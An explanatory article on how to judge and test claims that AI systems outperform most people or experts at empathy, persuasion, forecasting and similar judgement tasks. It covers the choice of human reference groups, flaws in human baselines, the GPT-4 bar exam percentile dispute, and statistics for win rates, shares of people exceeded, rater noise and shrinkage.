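# Where AI outperforms most people or most experts at empathy and judgement, and how to test such claims

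## What the claim means: "most people", "most experts", empathy and judgement

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text and write replies to users. Computers overtook people long ago at arithmetic and later at chess, where anyone can see who did better. In the 2020s, researchers have also compared language models with people on tasks that seemed to need human feeling or experience, such as comforting someone in distress, changing a person's mind, estimating the chance of a future event, diagnosing an illness and reviewing a scientific paper. The AI has often done better, and people describing the results tend to call it "superhuman", or better than most people or most experts.

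"Most people" and "most experts" cover findings of very different strength. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht found that raters judged GPT-4's replies to personal stories more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line volunteers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that AI shifted political opinions further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

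Of these results, only the debate one is a claim that AI beat people near the top of their field. The crisis-line comparison involved five volunteers trained for telephone calls, and the raters were scoring replies meant for somebody else. The forecasting result is a claim of parity with superforecasters, who made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these were fixed predictions from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated. The result doesn't show how the AI systems would do against a team of superforecasters working today.

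### Which humans "superhuman" refers to

"Superhuman" can mean better than the median person, the median expert, the best individual or the best team, among other things. Writers on AI use all four standards. Much of their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad ability and not just one skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies "super-human" to a system that works at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks, while Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, reserves the word for performance far better than the top humans. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and requires a superintelligence to exceed large groups of human experts. A system that matched a good professional in every field would therefore be superhuman by the definition in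 *Keep the Future Human* but fall far short of Manheim's. The word is usable only when it means better than a stated group of humans, called the reference group.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the targets. It ranks performance by percentile, above a level 0 for no AI.

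| Level | Threshold | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a 1971 program that obeyed typed commands about toy blocks |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
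| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, at level 1 overall and level 2 for short essays and simple coding. Those ratings are now out of date, but the paper's rule for choosing the comparison group has lasted better. Above level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so a test of English writing compares the AI with people who are literate and fluent in English.

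The online essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives an example of what the rule prevents. CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia on X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists in its study. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program was better than 99% of humans. The more useful figure for a hospital is that it was better than about 75% of radiologists, though this is very rough because the study had only four. The rule matters less for empathy and persuasion. Nearly every adult has comforted a friend or argued a case, so "better than most people" is a modest but meaningful claim because the skilled adults are close to the whole adult population.

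### Why persuasion is not like chess

A chess player's strength can be expressed as one number, the Elo rating, which rises with wins, falls with losses and changes more when the result is a surprise. *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts the average serious player at 1500, the best human at 2837 and the best programs at about 3700, so the best programs are superhuman whichever human they are compared with. The ranking also doesn't depend on human opinion of the moves because, as Manheim points out, the programs play one another and are ranked by the results.

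Persuasion has no such number. A persuader may shift a view slightly or overturn it, and the view may be a loose impression or a lifelong conviction. Some persuaders can study their target beforehand, which matters greatly to a salesman and hardly at all to a television presenter. Some want a changed opinion and others want action, and actions differ in size: the essay imagines a system that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 and worse than humans at getting them to join a monastery. It also matters whether people know that they are talking to a machine. An AI can lead on some of these dimensions and trail on others, and there is no agreed way of adding them up. (Even chess is less tidy than it looks. One commenter on the essay noted that an engine would cope badly with altered rules unless somebody trained it again.)

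This argument counts against using the word without specifying a dimension more than it counts against comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their dimensions in advance. They measured people's stated agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat of at most ten turns. The debaters had chosen the issues. Because people who change their opinion may not act on it, a separate experiment then compared AI with professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Each result supports a claim only about the dimension it measured.

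### Judgement, and an older defeat of the experts

A judgement task is one in which a person must weigh incomplete or conflicting considerations and no rule gives the answer. Deciding whether a frail patient should have an operation is a judgement task, but working out a drug dose from a patient's weight is not, because a formula gives the dose. A judgement can still have an answer that becomes known later. For example, a forecast that a ceasefire will last until spring can be checked in spring. Other judgements can't be checked this way. If a committee turns down a research proposal, nobody can see how the research would have turned out, so the nearest thing to a standard is the opinions of other experts.

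Tests that look alike can require different amounts of judgement. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, draws some questions automatically from economic and other data series and takes others from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chance of particular events. The Institute considers the platform questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often concern novel, one-off events. The data questions reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which suits a language model very well.

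Statistical methods were outperforming experts at judgement tasks long before language models existed. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed some 20 studies in which clinicians and a simple formula or table predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would offend again, how a student would do in training, or whether a patient would recover from psychosis. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two approaches in 136 studies of health and behaviour. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, and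 clinicians did relatively worse when their evidence included an interview.

These were still judgement tasks, because even the winning formulas were wrong about plenty of individual cases. They erred less often than the clinicians did, partly because a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time. The precedent is real but narrower than its reputation. Formulas tied with clinicians slightly more often than they beat them, the clinicians were working practitioners rather than the best of their profession, and every prediction could be checked against an outcome or a diagnosis. Meehl's result therefore doesn't extend to cases where people disagree about what the right answer would look like.

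### The parts of empathy

Psychologists use "empathy" for several things, and *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling while remaining aware that it belongs to someone else. Motivational empathy is concern for the person's welfare and a readiness to act on it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Davis and his co-authors make much the same distinctions and want researchers to use the narrower terms when they make claims.

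Expressed empathy is a separate quality: the understanding, validation and care that a reply conveys, whatever its author feels. Tests of written replies measure this quality. In one of their experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues had raters score each reply on features such as whether it paraphrased the experience, agreed with the person or offered comfort. A reply also gives some evidence of cognitive empathy, because it may name the wrong feeling, though a third party can only guess at the right one. These tests can't show whether the writer shares the person's feelings or cares about the person, because someone without real concern could write the same words. This is true of human writers too. A volunteer at the end of a long shift can write something warm while feeling nothing, and raters would give it the same score.

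AI may feel nothing, which raises the question of whether it should be called empathic at all. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, say it should not, at least in health care. According to the Daily Californian's summary, *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they hold that simulating empathy with AI is impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy. Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that people have limited time and emotional energy, so giving these to someone shows that the person matters. An AI's warmth carries no such message, because the AI would respond as warmly to anyone without giving anything up.

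On the other side, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), set aside whether AI can be empathic and ask whether its "expressions of empathy" leave people feeling understood and cared for. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, adds that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring an AI to share those feelings would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than the profession normally uses. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) gives up the search for one true definition, arguing that different uses require different sets of abilities.

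Much of this disagreement can't be settled by experiment. Montemayor and colleagues argue from a view of what empathy is and a moral premise about what patients are owed, and even very high ratings could not refute either. Perry's argument implies that people will value a reply less once they learn that a machine wrote it, which an experiment can test. Inzlicht and colleagues' case depends on the recipient of the reply, and they say that approval from third parties does not settle it.

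In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to the average of many guesses at a cow's weight, which is closer than most of the individual guesses. A language model draws on the comforting words of a vast number of people, and Thornton thinks it averages out their individual lapses. If so, it could console people better than most individuals can without going beyond what people collectively know about consolation.

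### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies a system, a task, a reference group, the conditions, a criterion (the standard for scoring performance) and a margin. The three results given at the beginning differ on all six.

| Part | Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-4 | Leading commercial models, with a prompt to supply information | Cassi AI's forecasting system, among others |
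| Task | One written reply to a personal story | Text chat in favour of a UK policy | Probabilities for future events |
| Reference group | Five crisis-line volunteers | 56 elite debaters | Median forecast of superforecasters |
| Conditions | No conversation; volunteers used to the telephone | Paid preparation and bonuses; AI free to write more, and faster | Human forecasts from 2024; AI with current information |
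| Criterion | Third-party ratings of compassion | Change in the listener's stated agreement | What happened |
| Margin | Higher average rating | 4.6 percentage points | No significant difference |

A claim about an AI system should describe the whole system, including any steps added around the model. Cassi AI's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines the reasoning and produces the final number. The program's accuracy is poor evidence about a chatbot that answers without these steps. The description should also include the number of attempts and their cost. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles on which the average online worker scores about 64%. It tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at about $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about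 $5 for a person.

The conditions of a comparison can favour either side. Morris and colleagues suggest that whether the humans should have tools depends on the real-life alternative to the AI. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be driving. In the debate experiments, the AI wrote far longer replies than the debaters, almost instantly, and its lead over specially coached debaters vanished when it had to keep to human length and speed. Both versions are fair tests, since people will meet the unrestricted AI, but the restricted version is a better guide to whether the AI's arguments are stronger word for word.

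The margin is the part that people most often leave out. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a formula for it, with teams of human experts as the reference group, working under the same constraints as the AI. Let *d* be the AI's average lead over the experts, *s* the standard deviation of that lead from task to task, and *n* the number of tasks. The margin is then

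*m* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*),

and the AI counts as superhuman on that family of tasks if *m* reaches a threshold such as 2. The trouble is that *m* measures how sure one can be of a lead and not how large it is. Suppose the AI leads by one point in a hundred, with a standard deviation of ten. On 25 tasks *m* is 0.5 and the AI fails; on 2,500 tasks *m* is 5 and it passes easily, with the same one-point lead. A useful claim gives the size of the lead along with its uncertainty.

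"Statistically indistinguishable" has the opposite weakness, because a sample can be too small or noisy to reveal a real gap. For Cassi AI's system, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. To show parity, researchers have to specify beforehand what gap would be too small to matter, and then collect enough forecasts to rule out anything larger.

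## Choosing the people the AI is compared with

A claim that AI outperforms people depends on measuring both, and researchers usually measure the people less carefully. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which are measurements of how a reference group performed on the task set for the AI. They assessed how each baseline was designed, run and reported, using a checklist based on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI robustly. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which Wei co-wrote, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) summarise the faults as samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different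 test questions for humans and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

Readers can check a study against the list in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The list covers how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and what time, resources and incentives they had. In safety testing, a baseline that is too high can do more harm than one that is too low, which makes the AI look better than it is. One of the standard's examples treats a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If those undergraduates had shared answers, and would have scored 45% alone, the testers would clear a model that scored 55% even though it outperformed undergraduates working alone.

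Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, had already made a similar complaint about tests of language understanding. AI systems had overtaken the human score on six of the eight popular benchmarks they charted. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the human baseline stood eighth on the leaderboard. But on almost all the tasks, the systems had taken the full test and the humans only a sample of it, which for one task was 100 questions, or 3% of the total. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key marks it as true that washing your hair with shower gel is bad. A system can reach the "correct" answer by picking up accidental patterns in the training data, which a person reading the passage can't do. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded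 that there was no real evidence that the systems were superhuman or that humans were still ahead. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but their improvement doesn't fix the flaws in the human baselines.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 reports on benchmarks in which an AI answers questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it was based on. Without a baseline, assuming that people would do well can exaggerate human abilities, a mistake that *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* calls "anthropofabulation". According to the paper, scientists who study animals often assume that simple tasks such as bending a wire into a hook are easy for humans, but when they test people, many of these tasks turn out to be surprisingly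 hard.

### Which population

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They argue that AGI should be measured against the full range of human ability, and that real-world tasks need knowledge people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. Romero and colleagues want to compare AI with the population of the whole world. Either choice defines "most people". A hospital or a law firm needs a comparison with specialists, like the one between CheXNet and radiologists. But specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, so the samples tend to be tiny. In any of these comparisons, the AI looks better the weaker the group it is compared with.

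The Metaculus Cup shows how large the effect can be. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and each Cup has about fifty questions. In the Spring 2026 Cup, a Metaculus bot that combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service placed 33rd against 1,130 humans, in the top 3%. Against the 54 humans who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it also placed 33rd, which is only the top 61%.

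The bot has the same rank in both lists because all 32 people ahead of it were regulars. The other 1,076 entrants finished behind it. The scoring explains much of this. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a peer score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than others on the same question, and a forecaster's rank depends on the sum of these scores, with zero for any unanswered question. Someone who answered five questions with an excellent average of 30 would total 150 and rank below a bot that answered all fifty with a modest average of 4, for a total of 200.

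The bot finished above nearly everyone in the final table, but this is poor evidence of skill because the ranking rewards participation. The bot may well forecast better than most casual entrants, though the ranking can't show that. Comparing it with the regulars, where it falls below the median, is fairer because they and the bot did similar amounts of work. That comparison is probably a little harsh on the bot, because people who forecast badly are likely to lose interest, which would leave regulars who are better than the typical entrant.

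The choice of group can even reverse a trend. In the Fall 2025 Cup, a Metaculus bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 23rd of 539 humans and 23rd of the 42 regulars. From that Cup to the next, it rose from the top 4% to the top 3% of all entrants but fell from the top 55% to the top 61% of regulars. The number of entrants had doubled, and nearly all of the increase was in people who answered few questions.

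None of these percentiles describes the best AI available. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a specialised system from the company Preseen came third in the same Spring Cup, behind two humans.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

An older claim did not state the comparison group at all. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, with 298 out of 400. OpenAI did not document how it calculated the percentile. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that a figure near the 90th percentile fits a chart from a February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and the median February score is about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez then compared GPT-4's same score with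 other test-takers.

| Reference group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Most states set the pass mark at 270, and an estimated 31% of first-time takers score below that. GPT-4 scored higher than 62% of first-time takers, but half of the people it beat had failed. Its percentile among those who passed is

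(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 31/69 ≈ 45%.

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

The lower rows are estimates. The examiners publish no official percentiles, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width from New York's pass rate. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected the re-estimate. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed unless the essay marks were wildly wrong. The dispute is over "top 10%", which most readers surely took as a comparison with lawyers. Even the last row isn't such a comparison, because passing an exam on general legal principles is different from practising law.

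### Recruiting people and checking their expertise

Representative samples cost money, so researchers often test whoever is easy to find. Romero and colleagues mention graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online). Graduate students will usually raise the human baseline on an academic test, and hurried crowd workers will lower it, so a convenience sample can bias the baseline in either direction.

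Romero and colleagues propose correcting for the sample afterwards. They give a language model a test question, the success rate of the people who took it and a description of those people, and ask it to estimate the success rate of the world's population, allowing for age, schooling, language and so on. They then convert the estimated rate *p* into a difficulty level,

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*),

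so that with a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2. When they used part of a tested group to predict the results of the whole group, the best versions of the method made small errors. That is encouraging, but it can't check the estimates for people whom no test has ever reached, and those are the people for whom the correction matters most.

With professionals, the tester also has to decide what counts as proof of expertise. A licence or job title is easy to verify and brings in a profession's ordinary members, including weak ones, so it suits a claim about typical practice. A qualifying test or a record of past results selects stronger people and suits a claim about the best. A headline is misleading if it describes one of these groups when the study tested the other. For six of its tasks, SuperGLUE used only crowd workers who had scored at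 or above the median in a training round. That removed careless workers but also many average ones, and the leaderboard still labelled the result "human". People who do well in a selection round are also partly lucky, so their scores in that round should not count towards the baseline.

Researchers disagree about how much practice participants should have. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends people who are new to the task, whereas Tedeschi and colleagues want testers to train people thoroughly, in proportion to the effort developers put into improving their systems. Each approach can suit a different kind of test. *A framework* illustrates its principles with a test of learning from a single example, which practice would spoil. In a comparison with working professionals, too little practice is the problem, because an unfamiliar format can hide skills they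 use every day.

### Pay and time

Pay matters because unmotivated people score low, which looks like a lack of ability. Pay for the tasks that Tedeschi and colleagues examined ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some studies did not report it. AI led by a wide margin on the $3.60 task, and Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the pay may be one reason. On a task with unreported pay, people got 18% of the answers wrong although each question had only two possible answers. Neither case proves that pay was the cause, because the tasks also differed in difficulty.

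Generous pay and bonuses for accuracy show what people can do when they try, but can also lead them to do better work than they normally would. A claim that AI exceeds human ability needs to be tested against people motivated in this way. A company deciding whether to replace a service needs to compare the AI with people's ordinary work, because a baseline from highly motivated people would make the AI look less useful to the company than it is.

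Time limits have a similar effect, which Kang and colleagues measured. They gave 960 questions about pictures, taken from ten benchmarks, to 120 people, 100 of them online. People saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around it, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the picture or both before and after. The online participants were right 66.9% of the time when they saw the picture briefly and read the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they knew the question in advance and had unlimited time. On the same questions, 13 of 20 AI models beat the human scores from the first condition, and only 6 beat those from the second. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues checked, only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

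A study's time limit should match the time people have when they do the work for real. A shorter limit will exaggerate the AI's lead. Unlimited time isn't always fair either, because some work has to be done quickly. For example, a person who takes a week to reply to a distressed friend has not done the task well.

### Tools and colleagues

A tester who removes people's tools gains control over what the test measures, but may measure people in a situation they never face. V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, has a published human accuracy of 99%. In a study by Kang and colleagues, participants scored only 61% on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited time and just two answers to choose from. They saw the pictures at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some of the details may have been impossible to see. Kang and colleagues recommend either allowing zoom or labelling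 the human score as limited by the display. Medical studies that test doctors without their usual tools raise the same issue.

Colleagues are harder to deal with, because a study can turn individuals into a team without mentioning it. Several of the SuperGLUE baselines took the majority vote of five people as the human answer, while another averaged individual scores. Suppose that each of five people is right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

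10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

An AI that is right 90% of the time would beat each of the five individuals but lose to their vote. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this, but it can still determine whether the AI or the group wins.

Combining forecasts can help the AI side too. In a separate tournament in early 2026, Metaculus compared bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. Metaculus also combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking medians, and compared the two teams. The bot team trailed by an average of 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead, so the difference was not statistically significant. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because luck can affect a ranking of many individuals more. The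 individual ranking is still the relevant one for someone hiring a single forecaster, but a lone professional is too weak a reference group for an organisation that can afford a panel.

### Whether the AI should work under the same limits

One view is that a study should compare people and AI as they normally work, without handicapping either. Burnell and colleagues support this for AI. They want to test the whole system, because its developer may not disclose how the parts fit together and the parts may not be separable. For people, the rule that Morris and colleagues apply to drivers and their safety aids would allow the use of search engines, notes and help from colleagues, if people have these at work.

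The argument for equal conditions is that comparing people and AI in their normal working arrangements can't show where a lead comes from. Burnell and colleagues admit this difficulty. If an AI can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. Crediting the model with the result is like concluding that a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. If people and machines take a test in different ways, their performance can differ even when their competence doesn't.

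Equal conditions are hard to arrange because the same rule can disadvantage one side much more than the other. The bar exam is closed-book for everybody, but GPT-4 had learned from an enormous body of text, and Martínez argues that it was in effect taking the exam with the books open. Slowing an AI to human speed in a debate disadvantages only the AI, and banning reference works mainly disadvantages the humans.

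For anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI, the comparison under normal working arrangements should carry more weight. It is the wrong evidence for a claim about skill, such as that an AI argues better or understands people better, because such a claim needs a second comparison under matched conditions. Burnell and colleagues set a sensible minimum for both comparisons: people should have access to the same tools that the AI is expected to use. This removes a handicap from the people without imposing one on the AI. A tester with more money can change one condition at a time, as Kang and colleagues did, to find effects that a single comparison between people and models would hide. Seeing the question in advance raised people's accuracy by 5.2 points when they had unlimited time and by 1.8 points when they had only a glimpse.

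### The age of the baseline

Reusing an old human baseline avoids having to test people again, and it lets researchers compare successive AI models with the same human results. ForecastBench uses superforecasters' 2024 predictions this way. But over time, published test questions and their answers end up in the training data of new models, so an AI may have already seen questions that were new to the humans. That would inflate the AI's lead. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private test questions, and Tedeschi and colleagues suggest replacing the questions from time to time.

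Many people, including professional forecasters, now use language models in their work, so a new human baseline may include AI help that older baselines did not. Testers have to prevent this if they want to measure what people can do unaided. If they want to measure how professionals perform today, they should allow AI use and record which participants used which tools.

Testers can keep a baseline useful for longer by releasing each person's answers along with a description of that person, as Tedeschi and colleagues recommend. Later researchers can then recalculate the result for a different group. Martínez had no such data for the bar exam, and had to reconstruct the distribution of scores from an average, a pass mark and a pass rate.

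## Working out what share of people the AI exceeds

Researchers who call a benchmark score "superhuman" often mean only that it is above average human accuracy, as Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. An AI that scores above the human average could be better than 55% of people or 99% of them. Other studies report a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work. A win rate of 60% means that one piece of the AI's work has a 60% chance of being preferred to one piece of a person's, but readers easily take it to mean that the AI is better than 60% of people. Only a percentile, or share exceeded, gives the proportion of people whose true average performance is below the AI's.

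### The formulas

Studies use different scales, so researchers usually divide the AI's average lead by the spread of the scores. The result is the standardised mean difference, or Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (*M*<sub>AI</sub> − *M*<sub>H</sub>) / *s*.

Here *M*<sub>AI</sub> and *M*<sub>H</sub> are the average scores of the AI and the humans, and *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, pooled across the two groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) compares an effect of that size to the difference in average height between 13- and 18-year-old girls.

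The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen AI score is higher than a randomly chosen human score. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, it is

*P* = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does. If judges always prefer the higher-scoring work, *P* is also the expected win rate. (When both replies answer the same message, a difficult message lowers both scores, and the win rate is usually somewhat higher than the formula predicts.)

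The share exceeded has a different divisor:

share exceeded = Φ((*M*<sub>AI</sub> − *M*<sub>H</sub>) / *τ*),

where *τ* is the true spread between people, meaning the standard deviation of their long-run averages.

Suppose that raters score comforting replies out of 100, and that the AI's replies average 10 points more than people's. People's long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5. But the replies of any one author, human or AI, have a standard deviation of 28, because some messages are harder to answer than others and raters' tastes differ. A single human reply therefore has a variance of 5² + 28² = 809, and a single AI reply has a variance of 28² = 784. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √(809 + 784) ≈ 39.9, so the AI wins a single pairing with probability

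Φ(10 / 39.9) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%.

The share of people it exceeds is

Φ(10 / 5) = Φ(2) ≈ 98%.

Both figures are correct because the AI is a little better than almost everybody, but the quality of a single reply depends mostly on things other than who wrote it. If judges compared each person's average over 100 replies with the AI's average over 100, the AI would score higher in about 94% of the comparisons.

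The win rate is more useful to someone who will receive a single reply, while the share of people exceeded is more useful to someone choosing who should write thousands of them. Neither figure shows whether the lead is large enough to matter. If people's long-run averages had a standard deviation of only 0.5, a lead of one point on a 100-point scale would also put the AI above 98% of them.

### A spread of ratings is not a spread of people

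This AI exceeds 98% of people, but a reader who divided its 10-point lead by the spread of individual ratings would conclude that it exceeds only about 64%. This mistake is easy to make because published studies nearly always report the spread of ratings and seldom report the spread between people.

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled studies of rated empathy and found a *d* of 0.87 in the chatbots' favour. This gives a probability of superiority of Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 73%, which they correctly describe as the chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. It does not mean that the chatbots were better than 73% of doctors. Without the √2, the formula gives Φ(0.87) ≈ 81%. This measure, called *U*<sub>3</sub>, is the share of human replies that scored below the average AI reply, so it isn't a share of doctors either.

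To work out what share of doctors the chatbots exceed, we need to know how much doctors differ from one another. If the spread between doctors were a third of the spread between ratings, the chatbots would exceed Φ(3 × 0.87), or more than 99%, of doctors. So 73% may well be too low. But a study can't establish the higher figure if only a few doctors wrote its replies, because we can learn very little from their ratings about how much doctors differ, and those few may have been unusually curt.

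### Noise, and the luckiest person in the sample

The spread between people is hard to measure because every score contains error. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) applies classical test theory to essay marking. This theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores.

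One person's rating is often unreliable. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of speaking tests for language learners, the reliability of a single trained rater's fluency score was only 0.37. The average of all 80 raters had a reliability of about 0.98. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters, each with reliability *r*, is

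*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which gives 0.75 for five such raters. AI judges, language models that score work in place of a human grader, are noisy too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times and found that about 45% of the variation in scores was noise. A single score had a margin of error of 1.2 points either way, while the average gaps between competing responses were only 0.19 to 0.36 points. Repeating the scoring reduces this noise, but it can't remove a bias that the judge has every time.

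Noise makes people look more different from one another than they are. If 100 people from the comforting example each write ten replies, their observed averages will have a variance of 5² + 28²/10 ≈ 103, and so a standard deviation of about 10.2 instead of 5. About 16 of the 100 will seem better than the AI, although only about two are. A researcher can recover the true spread by subtracting the variance that comes from noise, but only if each person has done the task several times.

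The person at the top of such a table is usually both good and lucky. In this example the top scorer out of 100 will average roughly 25 points above the human mean, which looks like a lead of 15 points over the AI. Statisticians correct for luck by shrinkage, which moves each person's score towards the group average:

estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average).

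The reliability here is 25/103, or about 0.24, so the best estimate of the top scorer's true lead over the human mean is about 6 points. That person seemed to beat the AI by 15 points but is probably about 4 points worse than it. After this kind of correction, none of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's.

Shrinkage can also hide a real exception, because it treats a brilliant person with few results much like a lucky one. Testing the top scorers again avoids both problems. The best of 20 AI models or prompts will also have been lucky, so it should be retested too. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false difference even if there are no real ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects for every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer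 not to report.

### Showing that AI and people are equally good

As with Cassi AI's forecasts, finding no significant difference between AI and people doesn't prove that they are equally good. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, found no significant difference in accuracy between AI models and non-expert physicians, with a p-value of 0.93. But the physicians' estimated lead of 0.6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points behind to 15.7 ahead, so either side could have been much better. Against physicians in general the result was again "not significant", although the best estimate put the physicians 9.9 points ahead. (The studies date from before mid-2024, so they are also poor evidence about current models.)

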